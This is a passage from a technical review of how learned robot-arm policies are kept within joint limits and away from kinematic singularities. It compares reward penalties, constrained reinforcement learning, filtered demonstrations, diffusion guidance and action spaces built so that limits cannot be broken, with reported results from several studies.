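Episode length also matters. Rana and colleagues ran every episode for 1,000 steps, whether or not the arm had arrived. If arrival had ended the episode, waiting for 1,000 steps would have earned a total reward of about 80, compared with a single reward of 1 for arriving.

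Their weighting was sound, and the policy learned good posture. The team tested it on the real arm with ten goals from the whole workspace. A classical controller, which uses the Jacobian to steer the hand to the goal, averaged an index of 0.063 and succeeded in 98.2% of runs. The learned policy averaged 0.080 but succeeded in only 78.6%.

The team trained the policy on goals from only one part of the workspace. Within that part, the policy reached its goals and kept the index high. The team also examined three goals outside it in detail. The policy failed on all three, often because the robot collided with itself or moved erratically.

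The main objection to relying on training is that it shapes what a policy does in situations like those it has met, but puts no bound on what it does in others. More varied training widens the range of familiar situations, but the range is still limited, and neither the policy nor its operator can detect exactly where it ends.

Rana and colleagues dealt with this by blending the policy with the classical controller. They trained several policies and treated disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar territory. For each joint, the blended command is

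μ = (μ_π σ_ψ² + μ_ψ σ_π²) / (σ_π² + σ_ψ²)

where μ_π and σ_π² are the mean and variance of the policies' commands, and μ_ψ and σ_ψ² are those of the controller. When the policies disagree, σ_π² grows and the controller's command dominates. The blend matched the controller's 98.2% success rate and averaged an index of 0.084. For the unfamiliar goals, however, it fell back on the controller's behaviour and lost much of the gain in posture. Reliability outside the training region came from the classical controller, and the learned posture did not carry over.

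Other published rewards of this kind give less evidence about whether the posture term works. *Reinforcement Learning with Prior Policy Guidance for Motion Planning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) simulated a satellite with two UR5 arms and added the average of their indices to the reward. In metres, the index of a UR5 on a fixed base never exceeds about 0.12, while the terms for hand position and orientation add up to as much as 4. The posture term could therefore have little weight against the task terms. The policy reached every random test target, but Cao and colleagues did not repeat the training without the index, so its contribution is unknown.

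The choice of weight matters less when the penalty applies only below a threshold. In *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions*, Lam and Chhabra (2025) subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the index falls below a set value. But a posture just under the threshold gets the same penalty as a singularity, so the penalty gives the policy no direction for getting out. In their simulation, the policy also sent its hand velocities to a classical controller with its own singularity avoidance, which may have been responsible for most of the result.

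### Budgets instead of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight, which has no physical meaning, with a budget that has one. Its usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds one or more costs to the ordinary reward. Training then looks for the policy parameters θ that

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ⁽ʲ⁾] ≤ dⱼ for every constraint j.

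The sums run over the steps t of an episode, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and dⱼ is the budget for cost j. For an arm, one cost could be 1 whenever a joint is within 5° of its stop, and another could be 1 whenever the smallest singular value of the Jacobian is below a threshold.

The most common way to solve such a problem is Lagrangian relaxation. It gives each cost a multiplier λ, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. With a single cost, one round goes as follows.

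1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Compute the average total cost per episode, C.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, using an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)), where α is a small step size.

λ rises while the policy is over budget, which penalizes violations more heavily, and falls once the policy is under budget, which gives the task reward more weight again. In one of their tasks, Kicki and colleagues gave such methods a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 10. With those values, an average cost of 30 raises λ by 0.2 per round in this plain form of the update. λ may need many rounds to become large enough, and the policy keeps violating the constraint until then, which is one reason to train in simulation.

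Even perfect training leaves some violations, because the constraint applies to an average. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each violating step has a cost of 1 and the budget is an average of 10 per episode, with no discounting. A policy that violates the limit in ten steps of every episode meets the budget. A policy that has no violations in nine of every ten episodes but spends the whole of the tenth against a joint stop also meets it. Both have the same average cost, though the second is far worse for the gearbox.

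A small budget does bound the probability of a violation. If the policy averages at most 0.01 violating steps per episode, then at most 1% of episodes can contain a violation. But this bound holds only for the mix of starting positions and tasks used to compute the average. Like a reward, it can fail when that mix changes.

Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve the problem either. The average cost can then never be below the budget, so λ can never fall. It rises whenever exploration produces a violation, until the cost term outweighs the task reward.

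### What the constrained methods achieved on an arm

Kicki and colleagues tested three constrained methods on a simulated KUKA iiwa. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each add the multiplier update to a standard learning algorithm. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) projects each updated policy back towards the set of policies that satisfy the constraints.

The first task was to move a 12 kg box, which is at the arm's payload limit, from one pedestal to another within two seconds, keeping it upright and avoiding collisions. The second was the air hockey strike. Both tasks had 14 constraints for the arm itself: a position limit and a speed limit for each joint. The speed limits ranged from 1.31 to 2.36 rad/s. The team trained each method with ten random seeds.

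All three constrained methods failed to learn either task well. Kicki and colleagues report that none came close to the better methods in air hockey, even though they relaxed the requirement that the mallet stay on the table, allowing these three methods to move it up to 2 cm above or below the surface. They plot the three methods' success rates and violations but don't list the values.

The team's own method did much better, with a scoring rate close to 100% in simulation when it also received a precomputed hitting posture and speed. Its network outputs a complete, smooth trajectory, whereas the other three methods output one action at a time. It also uses the constraint formulas to compute how a change in the trajectory changes each violation, which the other methods have to infer from sampled costs.

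It still uses multipliers, one for each constraint, and changes them by a percentage:

Δ log λᵢ = α log((cᵢ + β Cᵢ) / Cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the measured violation and Cᵢ its budget. With the published settings (α = 0.01, β = 0.1), a constraint's multiplier shrinks by about 2.3% per update when there is no violation and grows by about 2.3% when the violation is ten times the budget. The multiplier settles when the violation is at 90% of the budget, so this method's target is also a small, nonzero violation. In air hockey it had the largest joint-speed violations of the methods compared, though Kicki and colleagues call them relatively small and attribute them to very fast motions at the edge of the arm's abilities.

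The penalty also covers only the average trajectory the network proposes, so the random variations tried during training may violate the constraints more. On the real robot, the team ran 100 strikes with their method and 100 with ATACOM, which builds the constraints into the definition of the actions. The team's method hit the puck much faster but scored fewer goals, and its mallet sometimes flipped over.

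The comparison is weak evidence about joint limits. Keeping a box upright or a mallet on a plane leaves almost no room for error, and Kicki and colleagues attribute the failures to these complex combinations of constraints. None of the three methods was trained in this study with joint limits alone, which a policy can satisfy over most of the workspace without learning to avoid them. The study does show that a general-purpose constrained learner can fail on an industrial-size arm when the constraints are tight, and that it helps a great deal to know the formulas for the constraints, which are always available for joint limits and singularities.

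### Constrained training of large policies

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same framework to vision-language-action models. The best-known example is SafeVLA, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes as a CMDP in which the model maximises task return while keeping each safety cost within a set limit. The developers define unsafe events, set up scenes that provoke them, build costs from them and test the result in several scenarios. The survey's description includes no cost for joint position, joint speed or closeness to a singularity, so it gives no evidence that SafeVLA teaches a model to avoid its own arm's joint limits or singularities.

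*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a model inside a learned video simulator so that the robot doesn't have to make dangerous mistakes itself. The simulator predicts both progress and the future risk of collision.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that the multiplier's penalty on expected cost often leaves violations in place or makes the policy too cautious. It instead uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that determines the states from which a system can still avoid failure. A network learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot is in such a state. Training maximises reward where the robot is estimated to be safe, and teaches the policy to recover near the boundary of the safe states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports a large improvement over SafeVLA, with a cumulative safety cost 57% lower on average and a success rate 0.13 higher,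 though a substantial part of the cost remains.

*ShieldVLA* obtains its safety labels from a vision-language model that scores scenes against a written rubric. This works well for hazards that are hard to define, such as a cup near the edge of a table, but poorly for the arm's own limits, since a wrist singularity may look like any other posture on camera. Those limits are easier to include, however, because software can compute their cost from the joint readings without any labelling. The framework for teaching large policies about these limits exists, but nobody seems to have used it for this purpose.

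*VLSA* (2025) objects more fundamentally that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary at run time, so behaviour depends on the model's probabilistic outputs. *VLSA* argues this in favour of its own run-time constraint layer, but the results above support the argument. None of these methods reports zero safety cost or claims a bound for unfamiliar scenes. A constrained policy may still need fewer corrections than an unconstrained one, which is why some teams train with a run-time filter in the loop.

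### What a demonstration contains

Imitation learning has no reward to modify, so the policy can learn about the arm's limits only from the demonstrations. How much they show about those limits depends on how people record them.

When a person guides the robot by hand, every recorded posture is one the arm can reach. The person feels a joint stop as resistance and works around it. Copying joint angles from a leader arm to a similar follower has much the same effect. The data therefore reflect position limits, but only by containing no examples beyond them.

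Singularities leave no such trace, because a person who pushes the joints directly can move an arm through a straight elbow without any spike in speed. Manavalan and Howard (2018) point out in *Learning Singularity Avoidance* that an average user is unlikely to know to avoid such postures. In their example, an office robot learns to open a filing cabinet from a user who takes whatever grip is comfortable and may start with the arm fully extended. If the robot later has to pull the drawer straight back from that posture, it may move unpredictably.

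Manavalan and Howard's method is an early attempt to learn avoidance from demonstrations. It assumes that the arm has more joints than the task needs, so that each recorded motion is the sum of a part that performs the task and a part in the null space that only changes posture. The method separates the two parts and uses the null-space part to estimate a matrix A, which describes the directions of hand motion that the task constrains, such as the line along which a drawer slides. It then computes √det(A Aᵀ), a manipulability index for this task, and moves the spare joints in the direction that increases it.

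In simulations of a three-joint planar arm, with 1,000 training points for each of three tasks, the learned index had a normalised error of less than 10⁻⁵. On a real seven-joint arm, the error was about 10⁻². The simulated result is less surprising than it looks, because the method already had the arm's Jacobian and had to learn only which of its rows mattered to the task. The method also required the demonstrator to resolve the spare joints consistently, and its estimate is valid only for postures that the data cover. Its useful idea is to have people supply the task and use a formula to choose the posture.

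Demonstrations steered through an IK solver also record the solver's behavior. Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025), in *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, recorded two arms carrying a box together, with the second arm following the first automatically. When a singularity or joint limit prevented the second arm from following, it held its last valid posture until a feasible command arrived. A policy trained on such data could learn these pauses along with the task.

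Recordings from handheld grippers and videos of human hands contain no information about the robot's limits at all.

### Removing what the robot cannot do

The standard remedy is to filter the recordings. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which introduced the widely copied UMI handheld gripper, relies on such filtering to keep the resulting policy feasible and lists this reliance as a limitation.

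*Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) describes a current example. Software solves IK for the target robot, a two-armed Dexmate Vega, and replays each recording in a simulator. The team discards a whole episode if any part of it exceeds the robot's kinematic limits, or if any velocity, acceleration or jerk is above the 99th percentile for the dataset.

The second rule is simple, but its 99th-percentile threshold depends on how fast the demonstrators moved rather than on what the arm can do. If they all moved too fast for the arm, most of the excessive speeds stay in the data, and if they all moved slowly, the rule removes motions the arm could have performed. Because the rule discards whole episodes, it would remove nearly all the data if the fastest 1% of values were spread evenly, since almost every episode of several hundred frames would contain one. It is therefore usable only if these values are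 concentrated in a few recordings with abrupt motion.

A strict feasibility filter would also waste most of the recording effort, since fewer than a third of the human demonstrations mentioned in the previous section passed even a lenient check. Warning people while they record can reduce this waste. *RUMI* (2026) projects an image of the target robot into the demonstrator's headset, so that infeasible poses are visible immediately. Yin and colleagues report that a similar earlier system, ARMADA, raised the share of recordings that a robot could replay from 1.3% to 71.1%.

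The software by Yin and colleagues gives its warnings on a phone attached to the gripper, 60 times a second. A virtual arm on the screen turns red, and the phone vibrates continuously, when IK fails, the robot would hit itself or a joint would exceed its speed limit. The virtual arm turns yellow when a joint passes 80% of its speed limit or the manipulability index falls below a threshold, so a near-singular posture produces a warning but doesn't count as infeasible. The software stores these ratings with the recording, so users could filter out poorly conditioned postures or give them less weight in training.

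Filtering makes the region covered by the training data safer but also smaller, and a better check can't avoid this. A filter is most likely to reject motions close to the limits, which Yin and colleagues consider the most important for a robust policy. A policy trained without these motions doesn't learn to move toward the limits, but it also doesn't learn how to return if a disturbance or an error takes the arm there.

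### Learning what is feasible from experience

A gentler option is to give doubtful demonstrations less weight. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) does this without a model of the robot. Its method, EF-GAIfO, builds on adversarial imitation, in which a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's motions from the robot's, and the policy receives a reward when the discriminator can't tell them apart.

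EF-GAIfO adds a second network that learns to reconstruct the robot's own motions. It does this well for motions like those the robot has made and badly for others. The reconstruction error e of a demonstrated motion sets its weight:

f = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Demonstrated motions get full weight in the discriminator's training if their error is below τ_low and no weight if it is above τ_high. As the policy improves, the robot performs a wider range of motions and more demonstrations gain weight.

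The first test used a simulated point that had to cross a plane without exceeding a speed limit. In one setting, half the demonstrations were too fast. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for the same technique without weights and 20% for a method that weights demonstrations by quality. During training, the average weight rose from 0.14 to 0.92 for feasible demonstrations and from 0.02 to 0.14 for infeasible ones.

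In the second test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a gripper had to walk to an object and pick it up. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials and the other two methods in 10% to 30%, with ten trials for each setting.

Takebayashi and colleagues did not test a robot arm near joint limits or singularities, and it isn't clear that their method would work there. An arm never produces a fast hand motion through a singularity, so the network should reconstruct such a motion badly, and the method should give the demonstration less weight. But the arm can move slowly into a singular posture. Once it has done so a few times, the method would treat the motion as familiar and therefore feasible, even though the robot ought to avoid that posture.

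### How precisely a policy follows its data

All these methods improve the data. Whether clean data are enough depends on how closely a trained policy keeps to a constraint that every demonstration satisfies. Foland and colleagues measured this in diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

In their task, two KUKA iiwa arms lift a box from a table and place it on a shelf. The grippers must keep the same position and orientation relative to each other, or the box falls. The recording system enforced this to within 10⁻¹⁰ m, so the 200 demonstrations had almost no error. The team then made three less accurate versions of the demonstrations by adding smoothly varying errors that averaged 0.40, 1.01 and 2.02 cm. They trained 16 policies, one for each combination of four dataset sizes and four levels of error, and ran each 200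 times in simulation.

The policies output joint angles. Foland and colleagues evaluated these predicted actions rather than the measured motion, because an error-tolerant controller or a soft gripper could have masked the errors. The table gives the average position error between the grippers.

| Average error in the demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 cm | 1.32 cm | 1.24 cm | 1.22 cm |
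| 0.40 cm | 1.44 cm | 1.35 cm | 1.28 cm | 1.22 cm |
| 1.01 cm | 1.61 cm | 1.36 cm | 1.27 cm | 1.27 cm |
| 2.02 cm | 1.74 cm | 1.48 cm | 1.44 cm | 1.30 cm |

Even with 200 perfect demonstrations, the best policy was off by 1.22 cm and 1.80° on average. Increasing the number of perfect demonstrations from 50 to 200 reduced the position error by only 12%. Data quality mattered more with fewer demonstrations. The largest demonstration errors made the policy 26% less accurate with 50 demonstrations and 6.6% less accurate with 200. Quality affected task completion even more, with 50 perfect demonstrations producing more full successes than 200 of the worst ones. The curvature of the constraint had almost no correlation with the error, though the team had expected it might matter.

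A policy trained on 100 demonstrations with real arms completed the task in 73% of trials, with an average error of 0.81 cm and 1.04°. Foland and colleagues think compliant grippers and a firm grasp absorb such errors. Task success is therefore weak evidence that a policy respects a constraint.

Joint limits are easier to respect in one way, because they are inequalities and an error of a centimetre does no harm while the arm is far from them. Close to a limit or a singularity, a policy with the same error needs a margin, and imitation provides no way to set one.

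The figures may also understate the joint errors, because some joint motions hardly move the hand near a singularity. On the two-link arm with its elbow at 10°, a joint error of 0.1 rad in the combination that moves the hand least shifts it by only about 8 mm. A study of how well policies keep away from singularities would have to measure errors in joint space.

### Steering a diffusion policy towards feasible motion

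Because a diffusion policy produces its actions in steps, a designer can influence them on the way. Guidance adds a small correction to each step:

a ← D(a) − η ∇C(a)

Here D is the policy's denoising step, C is a cost such as the amount by which a joint exceeds its limit, and η sets the strength of the correction. The policy needs no retraining, and an engineer can change the cost for another robot. UMI-on-Air (Yin et al.) uses this approach to adapt policies trained on handheld data, with a cost that measures how badly the robot's controller would track the proposed motion.

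Guidance suits policies that output joint positions, because the penalty for exceeding a joint limit then depends directly on the action. If the policy outputs hand poses, the gradient has to pass through the inverse of the Jacobian, so the correction is least reliable near a singularity, where it matters most. Foland and colleagues add that a designer has to tune the guidance strength, that the penalty must be differentiable, and that guidance does not guarantee that the final actions will satisfy the constraint.

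A trained policy can also correct motion copied from a human. *DemoDiffusion* (Park, Bharadhwaj and Tulsiani, 2025) converts the hand motion from one human demonstration of a new task into robot motion, adds a moderate amount of noise and uses a pretrained policy to remove it. The result keeps the outline of the demonstration but is closer to what the policy learned from real robots. Across eight tasks on a real Franka arm, with ten trials each, this method succeeded in 83.8% of trials, compared with 52.5% for the converted motion alone and 13.8% for the pretrained policy alone.

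The pretrained policy learned from teleoperated robots, so the motions in its training data were feasible for those robots. But *DemoDiffusion* describes no term for joint limits or singularities. The method pulls a motion towards what is common in the data, and a common posture may still be close to a singularity.

Other methods use hard constraints instead of gentle guidance. Yin and colleagues describe two. DPCC projects actions onto a permitted set during denoising and tightens the constraints to allow for errors in its model of the robot. DDAT restricts each trajectory to a conservative estimate of what the robot's dynamics allow. Both need an explicit model of the robot, which makes the constraint independent of what the network learned.

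## Defining actions so that limits cannot be broken

Better training makes violations rarer, but a trained policy can still command one. A designer can prevent this by defining the policy's outputs so that none of them violates a limit. A policy that acts at random, as every policy does at the start of reinforcement learning, then stays within the limits as strictly as a trained one. The designer needs formulas for the limits and a model of how the arm responds to commands, both of which exist for joint limits.

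### Leaving room to brake

A joint moving at speed v with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 2 rad/s and 10 rad/s², that is 0.2 rad, or about 11.5°. Clipping position commands at the joint limit therefore acts too late. If the joint is moving at 2 rad/s and is 0.05 rad from the limit, the clipped command is a permitted position, but the joint would have to decelerate at 40 rad/s² to stop there. With the available 10 rad/s², it reaches the limit still moving at 1.7 rad/s.

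Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, intervene earlier. At every step they compute the lowest and highest acceleration from which the joint can still stop before its limit. The network outputs one number m between −1 and 1 for each joint, and the software maps it linearly onto that interval:

a = a_min + ½ (1 + m)(a_max − a_min)

The table shows this calculation for a joint that approaches its stop at 2 rad/s, can accelerate or brake at 10 rad/s² and receives a new command every 50 ms. For simplicity, the calculation assumes constant acceleration during each step and omits the jerk limit.

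| Distance to the stop | Lowest acceleration (rad/s²) | Highest acceleration (rad/s²) | Acceleration for an output of 0 (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 rad | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.40 rad | −10 | 8.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.30 rad | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.25 rad | −10 | −4.7 | −7.3 |
| 0.20 rad | −10 | −10 | −10 |

At 0.25 rad even an output of 1 makes the joint brake, and at 0.20 rad every output makes it brake fully. The same output therefore produces different motions in different states, so the policy also receives each joint's position, speed and acceleration.

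An earlier version, *TrueÆdapt* (Kiemel, Weitemeyer and colleagues, 2020), clipped the network's output to the permitted interval. All outputs beyond the same end of the interval then produce the same motion, so they can't be distinguished during training. It also had no bound on position. It relied on a reference trajectory that stayed clear of the limits, and it ended the episode if the arm strayed too far from that trajectory.

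### Jerk and the time between decisions

A jerk limit lengthens the braking distance because the deceleration has to build up. With a jerk limit of 100 rad/s³, the joint in the example would take 0.1 s to reach full braking and stop after 0.30 rad instead of 0.20. If it were still accelerating at 10 rad/s² when braking began, it would travel 0.67 rad (38°) before stopping.

Kiemel and Kröger compute a separate bound on acceleration for each limit on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, then use the tightest. The jerk bound lets the acceleration rise by at most the jerk limit times the step length. The position bound is the acceleration after which the joint, braking as hard as the other limits allow, would come to rest at its position limit. A joint can stay within every limit for one more step and still be unable to stop in time, so their calculation ensures that every later step has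 at least one permitted acceleration. The calculation takes 111 microseconds per joint.

The calculation also has to account for the time between decisions. Kiemel and Kröger compared their method with Reflexxes, a motion library that assumes the acceleration can change at any moment. At 300 decisions per second, the two gave almost the same trajectory. At 10 per second, the Reflexxes trajectory exceeded the position and speed limits, and at 4 per second it never reached either maximum. Large policies often output 5 to 15 actions per second, so a method that is safe only at high rates would not suit them.

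### Bounded actions against penalties

To test the method near the limits, Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated seven-joint KUKA iiwa to move all its joints as fast as possible. The best policy swings each joint back and forth between its position limits. They compared bounded actions with two kinds of penalty. The hard penalty set the reward to zero when a joint broke a position or speed limit. The soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of either limit. The table gives results from 1,000 episodes for each setting, with speeds and positions as fractions of their limits.

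| Decision rate | Method | Average speed | Episodes with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 Hz | Bounded actions | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 Hz | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 Hz | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 Hz | Bounded actions | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 Hz | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
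| 20 Hz | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The difference in average speed probably overstates the benefit for ordinary tasks, because this task rewards the behavior that the penalties discourage. The absence of violations applies more generally, because it follows from the calculation and holds even for random outputs.

In a second task, the arm had to balance a ball on a plate while moving. In simulation, the policy kept the ball in place in 99.4% of episodes at 20 Hz but only 0.5% at 240 Hz. Kiemel and Kröger explain that the robot's controller smooths rapid commands and the ball reacts slowly, so at high rates it is hard to link an effect to the action that caused it. Their 20 Hz policy also ran on a real KUKA iiwa without correction for errors in the simulation. The earlier clipping version, by Kiemel and colleagues, had a success rate of 82.0% on the real arm, compared with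 98.6% in simulation.

These guarantees cover the commanded trajectory. The real joint follows it with some error, and with a heavy payload the motors may be too weak to decelerate the joint as fast as the calculation assumes. Torque also depends on all the joints together, so separate bounds for each joint can't limit it.

### Keeping a braking manoeuvre in reserve

Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, added torque limits and collisions. Every 0.1 s, the software does the following:

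1. It maps the network's output to a permitted acceleration, as before.
2. It extends the resulting motion with a braking trajectory that brings the whole robot to rest.
3. It simulates both parts in a physics engine and checks them for collisions and excessive torque.
4. If the simulation finds no violation, the robot executes the new motion and keeps the braking trajectory in reserve. Otherwise, the robot follows the braking trajectory from an earlier step.

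The robot starts at rest and never leaves a safe posture without a checked way to stop, so it always has a fallback.

In one test, the simulated humanoid ARMAR-6 had to reach as many targets as possible with its two arms. Without the check, collisions occurred in 75.0% of episodes with a random policy and 64.8% with a trained one. With the check, there were no collisions. Adding the check after training reduced the number of targets the trained policy reached per episode from 18.6 to 14.9, and the fallback replaced 23% of its decisions. A policy trained with the check reached 16.1 targets per episode, and the fallback replaced 9.1% of its decisions.

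The team lowered the torque limits of an industrial arm by 40%. A policy protected only against collisions then exceeded these limits in 52.3% of episodes. The torque check reduced this to zero, while the number of targets reached fell from 8.9 to 8.2. With two arms sharing a workspace, violations fell from 84.3% to zero, but the number of targets reached fell further, from 8.4 to 6.2.

The software was set to keep objects 1 cm apart, but in one configuration they came within 0.19 cm of each other. Kiemel and Kröger explain that the software checked distances only 100 times a second and used commanded positions, whereas the measured distances came from the actual motion. A real installation would therefore need a margin for movement between checks and for differences between commanded and actual positions. They also ran a policy on a real KUKA iiwa and turned a monitor so that it blocked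 a target. The arm braked before reaching the monitor, although the policy had never trained with the monitor in that position. The software had the monitor's new position, as the method requires for every obstacle.

Stopping does not protect the arm from an obstacle that keeps moving towards it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the braking trajectory with a second policy, trained to evade obstacles, that takes over when the estimated risk of collision is too high. Both policies use the bounded joint actions, so the kinematic joint limits still hold whichever one acts, but avoiding collisions now depends on a risk estimate and a learned reaction.

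### What joint-space control leaves open

Kiemel and Kröger (2022) note that in joint space neither singularities nor spare joints "require special consideration". This is correct for the spike in joint speeds, but a task usually concerns the hand, and singularities still cause problems for the hand's motion.

An engineer might limit the elbow of the two-link arm from the first section to bends of more than 10°, to keep the arm from straightening. Near that limit, moving the hand outward at 0.1 m/s takes a shoulder speed of 0.57 rad/s and an elbow speed of −1.14 rad/s. If the elbow has to stop at its limit and the shoulder continues, the hand swings sideways off its path at 1.1 m/s, eleven times the intended speed, even though each joint stays within its own limits. Bounding the joints separately can't prevent this because it doesn't coordinate them when one has to brake.

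A tighter joint limit of this kind excludes the elbow singularity. It works poorly for the wrist singularity, because it would usually split joint 5's range in two, and for the shoulder singularity, because that does not correspond to a single joint angle.

The method also sets no explicit limit on hand speed. A stretched two-link arm moves its hand at 4 m/s when the shoulder turns at 2 rad/s. Kiemel and Kröger list such limits as future work. They tested no tasks that control contact force, and joint-space motion doesn't remove the singularity in those tasks. A force along the direction in which the hand can't move needs no motor torque, so the controller can't regulate it with the motors or detect it from their torque readings.

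### Moving along the constraint manifold

To coordinate the joints, a method has to treat all constraints together, as ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory behind ATACOM.

The designer first writes each constraint as a function of the state s that must not be positive, k(s) ≤ 0. For the upper limit of a joint, k could be q − q_max. Each constraint then gets a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining margin and turns the inequality into an equation:

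c(s, μ) = k(s) + μ = 0

The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy all these equations form a smooth surface, the constraint manifold. Every point on it corresponds to a safe state, so the arm stays safe as long as (s, μ) stays on the surface.

The next step finds the directions that do so. The method assumes that the system obeys ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u, where u is the command to the motors, and gives each slack variable its own dynamics, μ̇ = A(μ)u_μ. A is a diagonal matrix whose entries shrink to zero as the margins do. Setting the time derivative of c to zero gives

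ψ + J_u (u, u_μ) = 0, with J_u = [J_k G, A].

Here J_k contains the gradients of the constraints, and ψ = J_k f is the drift, the rate at which the constraints would change without any command. The complete controller is

(u, u_μ) = −J_u⁺ ψ − κ J_u⁺ c + B a.

Its first term cancels the drift. The second, with gain κ, pulls the system back to the surface after a violation. The columns of B span the tangent space, which contains every direction that J_u maps to zero. The policy's output a sets only the motion along these directions.

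For one joint with a speed command, the formula multiplies the command by α/√(1 + α²), where α is the entry of A for that joint's limit. A common choice is α = exp(βμ) − 1. With β = 10 and the margin μ in radians, the joint moves at 86% of the commanded speed at 0.1 rad from its limit, 54% at 0.05 rad and 10% at 0.01 rad.

This scaling also affects commands to retreat, so a joint near its stop has trouble moving away. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as one reason policies learn slowly with ATACOM. Their version computes whether an action would bring the system closer to each constraint and switches off the constraints the system would move away from. In simulation, policies learned much faster and, in some tasks, ended up performing better. The safety argument assumes a perfect model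 and a basis B that doesn't reverse the meaning of an action.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that a system that starts on the constraint manifold stays on it, and that one starting close enough returns to it. The theorem assumes that

- the relevant states form a bounded, closed set that the system never leaves;
- the constraint functions have continuous derivatives;
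- at least one safe state exists;
- wherever several constraints reach their boundaries together, the commands can influence each of them independently;
- the motors can always deliver the command that the equation requires.

Under the fourth assumption, a seven-joint arm can have at most seven constraints at their boundaries at once. The fifth assumption is the hardest to ensure. Liu and colleagues call designing constraints that account for motor limits an open problem. Kiemel and Kröger's braking calculation solves this problem for separate joints with fixed acceleration limits.

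If the model's error is bounded, the violation is too, and a larger gain κ makes the bound smaller. The theorem assumes continuous control, but a real controller updates its commands at intervals, which adds more error.

### When the constraint Jacobian loses rank

ATACOM computes a pseudoinverse of J_u instead of inverting the arm's Jacobian to follow a hand command, but J_u can also lose rank. Away from the boundaries, the positive slack entries in A keep J_u at full rank. At a boundary the slack entry is zero, so the rank has to come from J_k G alone.

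For a constraint on the hand's position, this brings back the kinematic singularity. Suppose the two-link arm faces a wall exactly 2 m from its shoulder. The gradient of the wall constraint is the first row of the arm's Jacobian, (−sin q2, −sin q2), which is zero when the arm is straight and its hand touches the wall. At that instant, no joint speed changes the hand's distance to the wall, so the fourth assumption fails.

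In practice, the software keeps the slack at or above a small tolerance. For a single constraint whose gradient has length σ, the correction that pulls the arm back then contains the factor σ/(σ² + α²), as in damped least squares with damping α. With β = 10 and a tolerance of 0.001, this factor can't exceed about 50, so the joint speeds stay bounded, but the correction shrinks to zero as σ approaches 0. If no command can satisfy all constraints, the pseudoinverse returns the command that comes closest, without any guarantee.

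Liu and colleagues encountered such conflicts when a simulated point robot had to cross a plane with ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns, at speeds up to the robot's top speed. When the robot knew the obstacles' exact velocities, it succeeded in 90% of episodes. It collided when several constraints were active and no safe action existed.

The rank condition also fails when the policy commands accelerations and the constraint concerns only position, because an acceleration doesn't change position instantly. Liu and colleagues therefore also limit the speed of approach. The simplest form of this constraint for a joint is q̇ ≤ p(q_max − q), where p is a fixed constant. A joint following this boundary at speed v must decelerate at pv, so p can be at most 5 for a joint that moves at 2 rad/s and can brake at 10 rad/s². With p = 5, the joint has to start slowing 0.4 rad before its limit, which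 is twice its shortest braking distance. This simple form therefore prevents the joint from using some of its range at high speed, while Kiemel and Kröger's calculation keeps that range available.

### Learning on a real arm

Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on air hockey with a KUKA iiwa. The policy commands joint speeds 50 times a second. There are 21 constraints, none of which concerns singularities. Fourteen keep the seven joints within their position limits, five keep the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and two keep the rest of the arm clear of the table.

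In simulation, at least one violation occurred in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because of the 50 Hz control rate and tracking errors. The team then gave ATACOM wrong values for the robot's maximum joint speed. Values that were too low generally led to fewer violations but slower shots. When the values were too high, ATACOM issued commands the robot couldn't execute, and the tracking controller reduced them to the real speed limit. This broke the assumption behind the guarantee and caused more violations. When the robot's abilities are uncertain, underestimating them is therefore safer.

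The trained policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% on the real robot, where the puck and the arm moved slightly differently. The team continued training on the real arm for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours. The success rate first fell below 12%, then rose to 71%, with violations close to zero throughout the evaluations. A conventional planner reached 30%, though its designers had optimised it for speed, and it hit the puck harder. The arm could explore for a day without damaging itself or the table, a benefit that good training alone can't provide.

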